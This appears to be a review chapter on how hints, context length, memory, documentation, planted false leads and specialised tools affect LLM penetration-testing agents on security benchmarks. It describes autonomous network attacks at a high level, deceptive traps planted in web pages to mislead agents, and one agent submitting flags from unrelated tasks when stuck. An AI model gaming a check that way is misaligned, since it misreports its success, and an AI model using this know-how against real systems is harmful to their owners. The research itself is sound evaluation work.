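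### Why agents missed weaknesses

Yu and colleagues say that agents missed weaknesses mainly because they misread long, unstructured scanner output. They base this on their reading of logs and do not report how many failures had this cause. They also did not test whether agents did better with shorter or better-organised output.

Missing knowledge could explain many of the same failures. An agent that found the vulnerable page and understood the flaw would still score a miss if it did not know the CVE number. The knowledge base raised recall to at least 80 per cent in every configuration without cleaning up the scanner output, so perhaps the agents could read that output well enough once they knew what to look for.

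Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *AgentCyberRange*: agents don't explore enough. Their web tests contain 110 weaknesses in 15 applications and come in three versions. The hardest gives the agent only the application's address, the next adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and the easiest also gives the type of each weakness.

Naming the vulnerable pages raised success by up to 21.8 points, depending on the agent. This is good evidence that not reaching the right page was a major reason agents failed. GPT-5.5 also found 35 per cent of weaknesses two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11 per cent of those six interactions away. This drop is weaker evidence, because deeper weaknesses may be harder to exploit for other reasons.

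Both explanations could be right, since the targets differ. Yu and colleagues put each weakness in its own container, while Liu and colleagues put many of theirs behind logins and several layers of menus.

Agents often failed even when they were told about the target. GPT-5.5 solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks when given only the application's address, and 33.0 per cent when also told which pages were vulnerable and what types of weakness they had.

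### BountyBench: from one line to a full report

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, increased the information in smaller steps. They used 40 weaknesses from 25 real software systems whose owners had paid outsiders for reporting them. One was in Lunary, a platform for building AI applications, where a user could delete a project belonging to another organisation. The agent received one of four amounts of information:

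1. *Nothing about the weakness.* The agent had the code and a running copy of the software.
2. *The weakness class.* For Lunary, this was "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key".
3. *The class and the report's title.* The title revealed that the bug let a user delete any organisation's project.
4. *The full report.* This typically gave the location of the fault and the steps to reproduce it.

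The vulnerability class is a fact about the target, while the full report is close to a solution. The report's title falls in between, because for a simple flaw like this one it nearly describes the attack.

Across eight agents with up to three attempts per task, success rates ranged from 0 to 12.5 per cent with no information and from 32.5 to 67.5 per cent with the full report. OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model ranked first without information, at 12.5 per cent, but fourth with the report, at 47.5 per cent. A simpler agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 5 to 67.5 per cent.

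Only part of this gain comes from the report. Agents that received it were also told what check their attack had to pass and any other details they needed, such as the identifier of the project to delete. Agents without the report had to find such details themselves.

Telling the eight agents only the class of weakness raised the combined value of what they found from $9,700 to $18,705. Individual awards ranged from $10 to $30,485, so a few large ones could account for much of the increase, and the agents may not have found twice as many weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer than 1,000 classes exist. Someone without the hint could therefore run an agent once for each class, at a much higher cost.

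Detection without hints has improved a lot since then. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that reported 44 of 46 BountyBench weaknesses (96 per cent), while the best earlier result it cites was 20 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with the original 12.5 per cent, because they require only a report that matches the known weakness, whereas Zhang and colleagues required a working exploit.

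### CyberGym: descriptions, crash traces and patches

CyberGym, a much larger benchmark, asks agents to reproduce flaws in the way programs handle memory. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, took 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent has to write an input that crashes the version from before the repair but not the repaired version. The benchmark has four levels:

- *Level 0* provides only the code from before the repair.
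- *Level 1* adds a short description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. It usually gives the type of flaw, its cause and its rough location.
- *Level 2* adds a crash trace, which lists the functions and line numbers involved when a known input crashes the program.
- *Level 3* adds the patch and the repaired code.

GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 per cent of the flaws at Level 0 and 9.4 per cent at Level 1. Wang and colleagues report that it did much better again at Levels 2 and 3. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses Level 1 because the crash trace and the patch provided at the later levels each reveal part of the solution. Even at Level 3, the agent has to construct an input that reaches the fault.

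Knowing where a flaw is can be especially valuable in a large program. *HoF-Bench* (2026) cites a small earlier experiment in which small open models were given the relevant code, already isolated. They reproduced much of the published analysis of flaws that leading models had become known for finding.

Current models do far better on CyberGym, but their published scores are little guide to how much the description helps them. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, the best Level 1 score rose from about 20 per cent at launch to 83.1 per cent in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90 per cent. Depthfirst also says that developers mostly still publish only Level 1 results. Measuring the description's effect would also require results for the same models at Level 0, where they don't receive it.

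Errors in the benchmark give some idea of what happens when the description is wrong. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) found 110 tasks whose description and patch both concerned a different flaw from the one in the benchmark's crash report. The model GLM-5.3 passed 63.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 90.0 per cent of the tasks in which they found no inconsistency. Triggering some other flaw accounted for 28 of its 70 passes on the mismatched tasks and 39 of its 1,052 passes on the consistent ones.

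The agent reached the intended flaw in at most 42 of the 110 mismatched tasks (38 per cent), compared with up to 87 per cent of the consistent ones. This suggests that a wrong description lowers the agent's success rate, but the mismatched tasks may also have been harder in other ways. A language model made many of the judgements about which flaw an input had triggered, and nobody has independently checked them. Over the whole benchmark, requiring the agent to trigger the intended flaw lowered GLM-5.3's score from 85.3 to 78.8 per cent.

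### Searching for longer instead

An agent with more time or money can sometimes find what it would otherwise need to be told. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair flaws in programs. Some agents received an input that crashed the program, along with the crash log. The others received only the code and the tools to build it, so they had to find a flaw and make a crashing input before they could write a patch.

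| Model and budget per task | Repaired the flaw with a crash input | Found and repaired any flaw | Found and repaired the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Removing the $10 cost limit greatly increased how often Claude Opus 4.6 repaired a flaw without the crash input, but made little difference when it had the input. The gap in success rates shrank from 46 to 23 percentage points, so about half of the crash input's apparent benefit at $10 came from making the search cheaper.

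The size of the gap also depends on what counts as success. Most programs contain more than one flaw, and an agent without information about its target cannot know which one the evaluators have in mind. Without the crash input, GPT-5.4 did 21 points worse when repairing any flaw counted as success, and 65 points worse when only the intended flaw counted. CyberGym's Level 0 has a similar problem, because an agent that finds a different flaw gets credit only if the later version of the program happens to have fixed it.

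These results also support the idea that the same flaws tend to be easy at every stage. When GPT-5.4 had found a flaw and produced a crash itself, it wrote a working patch 97 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent when it was given the crash input. The other newer models showed the same pattern. Results for the older models were mixed, perhaps because some runs hit the cost limit before finishing, as more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's did.

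The best agents now do well on some tasks with very little information. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a code repository and a description of the threats it faced, but not the type, location or number of its weaknesses. The best agent found and correctly repaired them in 67 per cent of tasks on its first attempt.

An agent that is told the weakness may still have most of the work to do. Crashing a program is much easier than gaining control of it, a distinction central to *ExploitBench* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on that benchmark but 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, another test of turning known weaknesses into working exploits.

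## When does text in the context window make an agent worse?

Facts about a target usually help an agent, but other text in its context window can do harm. A long history can bury an earlier finding or push it out of the window, guidance written for other problems can steer the agent towards the wrong method, and false statements on a target can lead it to look for something that isn't there. Models, including recent ones, generally lose accuracy as the volume of text grows. The evidence on surplus guidance is inconclusive. In the main experiment, the agent did slightly better with 60 times as much documentation, but the difference could easily be chance. By contrast, a single misleading note on a web page could reduce one model's successes by half or more.

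### Accuracy as the window fills

Deng and colleagues measured how the amount of text in the context window affects a model's performance, to decide when PentestGPT v2 should start compressing its history. They wrote 50 tasks based on a GOAD network separate from the one in their main tests. Each task gave the model a description of the situation, some earlier tool output and one instruction with a clear correct response, such as finding a service account's password in the output and trying to log in with it. They then padded the prompt with real scanner results and session histories until it filled between 10 and 90 per cent of the context window. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted every version three times.

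Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent until the context window was 40 per cent full. It fell from 94 per cent at that point to 78 per cent when the window was 60 per cent full and 61 per cent when it was 80 per cent full. In the failures beyond 40 per cent, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in the prompt 42 per cent of the time, invented tool output 31 per cent of the time, and ran a plausible but wrong command 27 per cent of the time.

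It is unclear how far the 40 per cent threshold applies to other models. Forty per cent of the window is about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Deng and colleagues give only combined figures for their three models, so we can't tell whether the share of the window or the number of tokens matters. Those models date from 2024, and PentestGPT v2 ran on newer ones.

The padding, which was output from real attacks, also contained other accounts, passwords and addresses that a model can confuse with the right ones. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of competing information in five small open models. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed 97 to 100 per cent accurate on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them did so up to 32,000. A few sentences that contradicted the evidence removed most of the accuracy. The largest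 model had only 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the models that run security agents. Still, it suggests that similar-looking login records are a bigger problem than the same amount of unrelated text.

### Do newer models still decline?

Models with longer windows still get worse as the input grows, although some lose little. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Each model's average score over lengths up to 1 million tokens was lower than its average over lengths up to 128,000, by a mean of 24.3 per cent. The fall ranged from 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5 per cent for GLM-4.7 with reasoning turned off. When an input was longer than a model's window, the software cut out the middle, so part of the fall for some models reflects missing text.

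The decline also depends on the task. Scores fell most on retrieval (finding facts in a long text), which an agent relies on when it needs a password from an old log. They fell less on understanding code. GPT-5.2, the model in Deng and colleagues' ablation, dropped from 88 to 47 points on retrieval but still scored 98 on learning from examples in the prompt.

Models also did worse with longer inputs in other tests. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents did not mention. GLM 4.5 Air, for example, did so 12 per cent of the time, up from 3 per cent. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy on inputs longer than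 16,000 tokens and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

### A known flaw in two amounts of code

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan reports an early measurement from security work. He had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. He gave OpenAI's o3 some of the server's code, named the general type of flaw to look for, and ran the same prompt 100 times without tools.

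o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of code (27,000 tokens), but in only 1 of 100 when given about 12,000 lines (100,000 tokens). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise about 3.5 per cent of the time. Current models detect far more, so the rates themselves are out of date.

But the larger input included the code for logging off, which the smaller one left out, and o3 found a second flaw there that Heelan hadn't known about. Heelan had also chosen the smaller input to contain everything needed to understand the first flaw, and somebody searching for an unknown flaw can't trim the code so precisely.

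### How an agent loses a password

An agent can lose a password if the password drops out of the context window, or if the model overlooks it while it is still there.

Noumi and colleagues estimate how soon the first kind of loss begins. If a model has a 200,000-token window, instructions and tool schemas take up 12,000 tokens, and each phase of a test adds about 28,000 tokens of tool output, the window is full after 188,000 ÷ 28,000, or about 6.7, phases. Their own agent once wrote a report that contradicted itself because evidence from early in the scan had already left the window. The model could not detect the loss because it had no way to distinguish text that had left the window from text that had never existed.

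In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues read, agents that had lost a password either searched for it again or failed to log in. PentestGPT v2 addresses this by saving findings in a database. A saved password stays available however long the history grows, and it returns to the prompt with a few relevant facts instead of thousands of lines of old output. When the agent finds a new password, the planner also rechecks abandoned paths that the password might reopen.

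Other agents rely on the model to save such facts. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes one, SickHackShark, whose prompt requires the model to write down credentials and vulnerabilities as it finds them.

### Does external memory help?

A small experiment in *APT-Agent* (2026) favours structured records over summaries. The researchers ran a penetration-testing agent five times with each of several kinds of memory:

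| Memory | Successful runs | Duplication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Periodic summaries | 1 of 5 | 69% |
| Structured log of commands and outcomes | 5 of 5 | 17% |

With only five runs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the structured log and the full conversation about one time in six. However, the duplication rates show the same pattern and suggest a reason for it. The summaries often left out essential details, and the agent repeated what it had already tried.

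*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on long chains of business decisions and also found that compressing the history made them worse. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 per cent with the full history and by about 50 per cent with a compressed one. Padding the history lowered success overall but did not make it fall faster with each doubling. Agents therefore seem to fail at long tasks partly because there are more steps, even when they have the full history.

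Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, found no benefit from extra memory in two versions of PentestGPT. The newer version, running Claude Opus 4.8, already saved everything in a database, but its planner saw only the most recent part. When the researchers let the planner look up older notes, the results didn't improve, because the agent already broke into all three practice machines without them. It never repeated a task with or without the notes, so there was no forgetting for them to prevent.

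The older version, running Kimi K2.5, had the notes only on the easiest machine. They did not improve its results, and each round of reasoning took 2.9 times as long with them. Consulting notes can also use up an agent's limited turns. During development, one run of the newer version ended a step short of full control because the part that ran commands had spent turns looking things up in the notes.

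Lovelace and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 three times against Enigma, a much longer machine, without the extra notes. All three runs failed, again without repeating a task. In each run, the planner created 56 to 59 tasks, which kept testing the same two services in new ways and hardly ever tried to exploit anything. Better planning would probably have helped more than better memory, but forgetting does still happen. In one failed run of the older version, the agent analysed a recording of network traffic again as if it had never seen it.

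These results are compatible with Deng and colleagues' ablation, in which the memory system produced a gain of one host on GOAD. A GOAD run took a median of 234 model calls, long enough for an agent to forget earlier information. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the 8-point gain on XBOW, where the median task took only 12 calls. The tasks solved only with memory may have been unusually long, or the system may have helped by keeping prompts short and well organised.

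### Sixty times as much documentation

Even a short manual can push an agent towards the wrong method. Hugglestone and colleagues tested their agent, STRIATUM-CTF, on 15 capture-the-flag challenges with four levels of documentation, keeping the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and the tools the same. The agent attempted each challenge three times at each level, making 180 runs of up to an hour each.

| Documentation | Tokens | Successful runs |
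|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| + lessons from earlier sessions | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| + attack templates instead of lessons | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

Success rose at every level, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.71). *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same runs, reports a difference of 8.9 points between the lowest and highest levels (95 per cent confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6).

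That interval is consistent with both a modest harm and a large benefit, so the study shows neither that documentation helps nor that the agent does equally well without it. To show equivalence, the researchers would have needed to choose in advance a margin too small to matter, such as 5 points either way, and find an interval entirely within it. Even if the runs were independent, they would have needed about 290 runs at each level for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 8.9 points.

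The challenges were also too easy to reveal much, since the agent solved nine of the 15 every time at every level. On the other six, success rose from 44 to 67 per cent, but with 18 runs per level the rise could be due to chance. Some runs also failed because a tool never replied, which adds noise unrelated to the documentation.

Most of the rise came from one memory-corruption challenge, which the agent solved in all three attempts with the full documentation and in none of the nine attempts at the other levels. Without that challenge, the success rates for the four levels are 83, 88, 90 and 86 per cent, and the full documentation ranks third.

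### The timing and power-analysis challenges

In one challenge, the agent had to recover a PIN from small differences in how long a program took to run. It failed all six attempts with only tool descriptions or with the added lessons, but succeeded in two of three with the attack templates. Without guidance on timing, the agent used symbolic execution, a method that works out which inputs lead a program to a given point and is useful for many puzzles but not this one. Nothing in the tool descriptions suggested measuring time.

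With the full documentation, which included the same templates, the agent solved the timing challenge once in three attempts. Chacko and colleagues suggest that the added lessons pushed it back towards symbolic execution, and they cite this as a case where more guidance made performance worse. However, the agent also chose symbolic execution when it had no lessons, and it did worse with tool descriptions alone, never solving the challenge. The drop from two successes to one is much too small to show harm.

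The opposite happened on a power-analysis challenge, where the task is to recover a secret from measurements of a device's electricity use. The agent succeeded in all three attempts with only tool descriptions, but in one of three with the full documentation. Hugglestone and colleagues noted that the agent sometimes forgot things and ignored instructions when it had the most documentation, which offers some support for a real effect. But a difference between three successes and one is also common by chance, especially when someone picks the most striking cases from 15 challenges.

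The amount of text alone is unlikely to be the cause, because 36,001 tokens would fill only 18 per cent of a 200,000-token window. Guidance can make an agent worse by drawing its attention to the wrong idea, as a true hint about response times seemed to do in Kettle's HTTP Terminator test.

### When guidance might be redundant

Chacko and colleagues compare the documentation with Agent Skills, packages of instructions that an agent loads when needed. They cite SkillsBench, a benchmark in which Skills raised success by an average of 16.2 points but made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. They propose that guidance helps less when tools return clear, fast and consistent feedback, because the agent can learn from its mistakes during the task.

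The idea is plausible, but the 180 runs can't test it. The agent had the same tools and feedback at every level, and the interval for its gain includes 16.2 points. Another explanation is that the challenges were easy, and an agent that already succeeds 78 per cent of the time has little room to improve. Testing the hypothesis requires an experiment that varies both the documentation and the quality of the feedback. STRIATUM-CTF also loaded all its documentation at the start, whereas an agent with Skills would open only the parts it selected.

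Whether extra material distracts a model depends partly on the model, so a result from one model is a poor guide to how much material to give another. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) added related code to functions that models were checking for flaws. With the code that each function called included, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on C programs fell from 75.6 to 51.0 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change.

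### False leads planted in a target

Security agents read text that their opponents may have written. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when some of that text is false. They built 11 web challenges that had never been public, then added short traps to the pages the websites returned. One trap was a note pointing to a fake administration page, and another suggested a false flag format. Some traps gave the agent an instruction, while others only offered false evidence. The vulnerable code, the route to the solution and the flag check stayed the same.

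Six models first attempted the challenges without traps and recovered 41 per cent of the flags. The researchers then tested the three strongest open models with 14 traps, one at a time, and GPT-5 with the five most damaging. They ran 605 trials without traps and 3,061 with them. Their main results come from about 1,170 of the trials with traps, which used one of two prompts and the five challenges with the highest success rates.

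The effect on success varied widely across models. Traps that offered a false goal or a tempting place to explore reduced GPT-OSS 120B's successes by roughly half to two-thirds. Gemma-4 31B lost almost none of its successes, DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell in between, and GPT-5 also lost some.

Extra work was much more consistent. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. On one simple challenge, Gemma went from about 10 turns to 49 when it was shown a fake error page, although it still succeeded every time. Under a tighter budget, some of these slow runs would have failed.

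The researchers also recorded whether agents visited the decoys:

| | Gemma-4 31B | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without traps, five challenges | 88% | 96% | 76% |
| Trapped runs that visited a decoy | 39% | 57% | 47% |
| Success after visiting a decoy | 70% | 87% | 28% |
| Success without visiting one | 92% | 85% | 65% |

DeepSeek visited decoys most often but succeeded about as often when it did as when it didn't. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on them, compared with about 4 for the other two. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a false lead quickly matters more than avoiding it. The data fit that conclusion, but the comparison wasn't controlled. An agent that is already stuck has more time to visit a decoy, so some of GPT-OSS's low success rate after visiting one may have other causes.

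Some of the overall loss may also have causes other than the traps. The researchers chose the five challenges for their high success rates and used the same runs as the baseline. A few of those rates were probably too high by chance and would have fallen in a second test without traps. The researchers also didn't test the effect of adding harmless text, although the traps were so short that length is unlikely to explain the larger losses. They ran only five trials for each combination of model, challenge and trap.

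The agents could check any flag they found, so they didn't accept fake ones as successes. A real penetration test has no such check, so the same false evidence could end up in the final report. Similarly, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that an author's identity, notes on a change and earlier verdicts can bias a model's judgement of whether code is safe.

A short, relevant warning can make agents much better at recognising deception. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested agents on networks containing honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attackers. Agents identified 19 per cent of the honeypots when given an ordinary prompt and 97 per cent when the prompt explained the known signs of deception. They wrongly flagged the real service only 0.7 per cent of the time. The signs appeared about equally often in both groups, so the agents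 with the ordinary prompt had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. However, the honeypots were well-known programs with published signs, and an unfamiliar decoy would be a harder test.

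## Do stronger models make specialised tools unnecessary?

Stronger models can replace some specialised tools but not others. A model that writes correct commands doesn't need software to fix its syntax, and one that can reproduce a famous attack doesn't need a library that stores it. But finding a machine's open ports requires sending traffic to it, so an agent always needs a way to run programs and reach its target. The experiments best known for showing that agents can manage without special tools still gave them a Linux machine full of security software, and left out only the custom layer between the model and that software. How much that layer helps depends on the model, the task and the quality of the layer.

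### Debuggers and plain agents in 2024

In 2024, several teams raised models' scores by giving them the tools a human analyst would use. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, built a framework called Naptime. It gave a model a source code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations, a debugger for examining a running program, and a reporter that triggers an automatic check of the solution.

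Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, a Meta benchmark on which models had done badly. In one group of tasks, the model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The original test showed the model the program's code and required it to answer without reasoning first or trying anything out. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

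| Model | Original test, 1 attempt | Original test, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With 20 attempts, Naptime added 0.80 to GPT-4 Turbo's score but only 0.02 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which suggests that tools don't mainly make up for a model's weaknesses. Glazunov and Brand explain that an agent has to chain several tool calls correctly to benefit from the framework, which smaller models struggle to do. The smaller models also did worse because the prompt didn't mention that the program had a vulnerability. Adding one sentence with this information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score from 0.26 to 0.72.

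These gains can't all be credited to the debugger, because Naptime also gave the models room to reason and up to 16 steps per attempt, and the published results don't separate the effects of these changes. The framework helped less on a harder group of memory-corruption tasks, where it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts from 0.32 to 0.55 once the researchers had removed an accidental shortcut from the tasks.

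EnIGMA, also from 2024, let a model use interactive programs such as debuggers, which stay open between commands. It solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level.

Less than three months later, the research group Palisade did better without interactive tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) report that their agent solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks (95 per cent). It used GPT-4o (May 2024) for most of the work and o1-preview (September 2024) for planning. The researchers excluded 15 other tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Even if all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the 85 remaining tasks, it would have solved only 85 per cent of them. However, Palisade's agent had up to five attempts at each task, and the models may have seen some of the answers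 in training. An earlier version of the agent sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it was stuck.

Palisade's "plain" agent still had plenty of tools, because it ran on Kali Linux and the researchers installed other programs that the model had tried to use. The agent solved 81 tasks with the full setup, 78 without the added programs, and 73 without *structured output*, which forces the model's reply into a fixed format that the harness can read. On these easy tasks, getting commands to the machine reliably mattered more than having extra programs.

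### Twelve points with GPT-4o, three with GPT-5

The same change to an agent can matter a great deal with one model and hardly at all with another. Deng and colleagues ran five older agents with several models on XBOW, the set of short web challenges. Two of the agents show the problem clearly:

| XBOW tasks solved | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
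| PentestGPT | 27% | 42% | +15 points |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% | +6 points |
| **Gain from the better agent** | **+12 points** | **+3 points** | |

Suppose a team replaces PentestGPT with VulnBot and GPT-4o with GPT-5. Its completion rate rises by 18 points, from 27 to 45 per cent. If the team changes the agent first, the agent seems to contribute 12 points and the model 6, but if it changes the model first, the model seems to contribute 15 and the agent only 3.

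Both accounts are correct. Starting from 27 per cent, the better agent by itself adds 12 points and the newer model by itself adds 15, but together they add 9 points less than the sum:

27 + 12 + 15 − 9 = 45

The −9 is called an interaction, and it arises here because the two upgrades partly fix the same failures. Averaging over the two possible orders of upgrading attributes 7.5 points to the agent and 10.5 to the model, but switching to VulnBot would add about 3 points for a team already using GPT-5 and about 12 for a team still using GPT-4o.

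Even the 12 points don't measure the effect of tools alone, because both agents work through ordinary shell commands and VulnBot differs from PentestGPT mainly in how it plans and divides the work. PentestAgent, the only one of the five that calls its tools through separate functions, kept its lead over PentestGPT. The lead was 7 points with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and 5 to 8 points in every other configuration. It may come from PentestAgent's functions, the reference material it looks up, or its several cooperating agents.

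Deng and colleagues conclude that the gaps between agents shrink by over half between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but this depends on how they measure a gap. They divide the best agent's lead by the worst agent's score, which gives 44 per cent with GPT-4o and 22.5 per cent with GPT-5. Much of that fall comes from the worst score rising from 27 to 40 per cent. The lead itself fell by only a quarter, from 12 points to 9. The best agent had 16 per cent fewer failures than the worst with GPT-4o and 15 per cent fewer with GPT-5, so the gap measured by failures almost stayed the same.

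### A lead of 24 to 31 points with later models

The same paper contains the best evidence that a well-built agent still matters. Deng and colleagues compared their own system, PentestGPT v2, with four of the older agents using GPT-5.2 (December 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), each with and without extended reasoning. PentestGPT v2 beat the best older agent on XBOW by 24 to 31 percentage points in all six configurations. The lead was largest with Claude Opus 4.5 in extended-reasoning mode, where PentestGPT v2 scored 91 per cent and the best older agent scored 60 per cent.

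Extended reasoning raised every agent's score on XBOW, but it didn't consistently narrow the lead. The lead stayed at 24 points with GPT-5.2, grew from 27 to 31 with Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 30 to 25 with Gemini 3 Pro.

The quality of the added software probably explains why some agents lost their advantage while PentestGPT v2 had a large one. With GPT-5.2, the four older agents solved an average of 55 per cent of XBOW and the plain-shell version of PentestGPT v2 solved 54 per cent, so by the end of 2025 the older agents' extra software added almost nothing on average. In the ablation, PentestGPT v2's additions raised its score by 31 points with the same model.

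This evidence comes from PentestGPT v2's own developers, who ran the older agents with default settings. They didn't test PentestGPT v2 with GPT-4o, so we can't tell whether its lead over the older agents grows or shrinks as models improve.

Results on GOAD, the imitation company network, suggest that newer models can make up for missing specialised functions. With GPT-5, Cochise took over two hosts using its built-in Active Directory attacks, while VulnBot took over only one. With GPT-5.2, VulnBot also took over two. However, a difference of one host on one network is weak evidence, and Cochise wasn't tested with GPT-5.2.

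### Incalmo: five commands for attacking a network

Specialised tools show their largest measured benefit in attacks that cross many machines. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines, some modelled on real breaches. One is based on the 2017 breach at Equifax, the American credit bureau, in which attackers broke into a web server, found passwords there and used them to copy data from 48 databases.

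The Incalmo system gives the model five high-level commands: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. The model decides which command to use and where. Ordinary software then carries it out, choosing suitable attacks from a library and keeping a reliable connection to each captured machine. The model can also query a database of what it has found so far and a service that suggests routes to a target.

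Incalmo was compared with a baseline that had a plain shell and an expert-written prompt. Both used Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and had five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network.

| Result on 40 networks | Plain shell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at least one target in at least one attempt | 3 | 37 |
| Captured at least one target in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Captured every target, counting all five attempts together | 0 | 9 |

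Singer and colleagues found two reasons in the logs why the shell agent did so badly. On the networks they examined, 47 to 90 per cent of its actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. When it did try something relevant, it often got the commands wrong.

Small errors add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack needs ten tasks and the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. If it can't retry, it completes all ten in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of attempts. At 99 per cent reliability per task, that rises to 90 per cent. Successful attacks on these networks took between 5 and 104 tasks, so dependable software can turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds, without any change to the model.

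Further tests on ten of the networks support this explanation. Incalmo succeeded on six to nine of them with each of ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 (late 2024). When the researchers replaced the five high-level commands with 19 low-level ones, such as reading a file, no model succeeded on any network. Removing access to the database and the route service had a smaller effect, with models succeeding on one to five fewer networks.

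The failure with low-level commands shows that structured tools aren't automatically useful. The model still had a fixed list of valid actions, but it had to put together long sequences of them itself. A plain shell did slightly better on the same ten networks, with at least some success on two.

Another test replaced the software behind the five commands with language models. The attack failed on all three networks tested when Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) carried out every command. It succeeded on all three when the model carried out only the moves between machines, and ordinary software did the rest.

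Caldera, an automated attack tool with over 1,000 actions but no language model, also made little progress on the ten networks and often attacked its own machine. The benefit therefore came from combining a model's choices with reliable execution.

Incalmo succeeded partly because its tools suited the test. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, acknowledges that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and that attacking real networks would require new ones. If Incalmo's library lacked an attack for a network's weakness, the high-level commands would have nothing to run against it.

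### The Equifax network with standard tools only

By early 2026, a newer model could sometimes succeed without the toolkit. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) succeeded on "a minority of the networks" with only standard, open-source tools. It copied all the simulated personal data out of the Equifax network using a shell on a Kali Linux machine.

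Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 step by step. With only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for files, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model copied data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5, with only a shell, scanned the web server, recognised a sample application on it and wrote, from memory, a working attack on a flaw from 2017.

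However, the newer model was unreliable. It succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax network, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. On five of the nine networks in this round of tests, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

The 2017 flaw is also one of the best documented in the field, because it led to the Equifax breach. In this case the model's memory replaced Incalmo's attack library. If a flaw were published after the model's training ended, the model would have to look up the attack or work it out, while developers could simply add it to a library.

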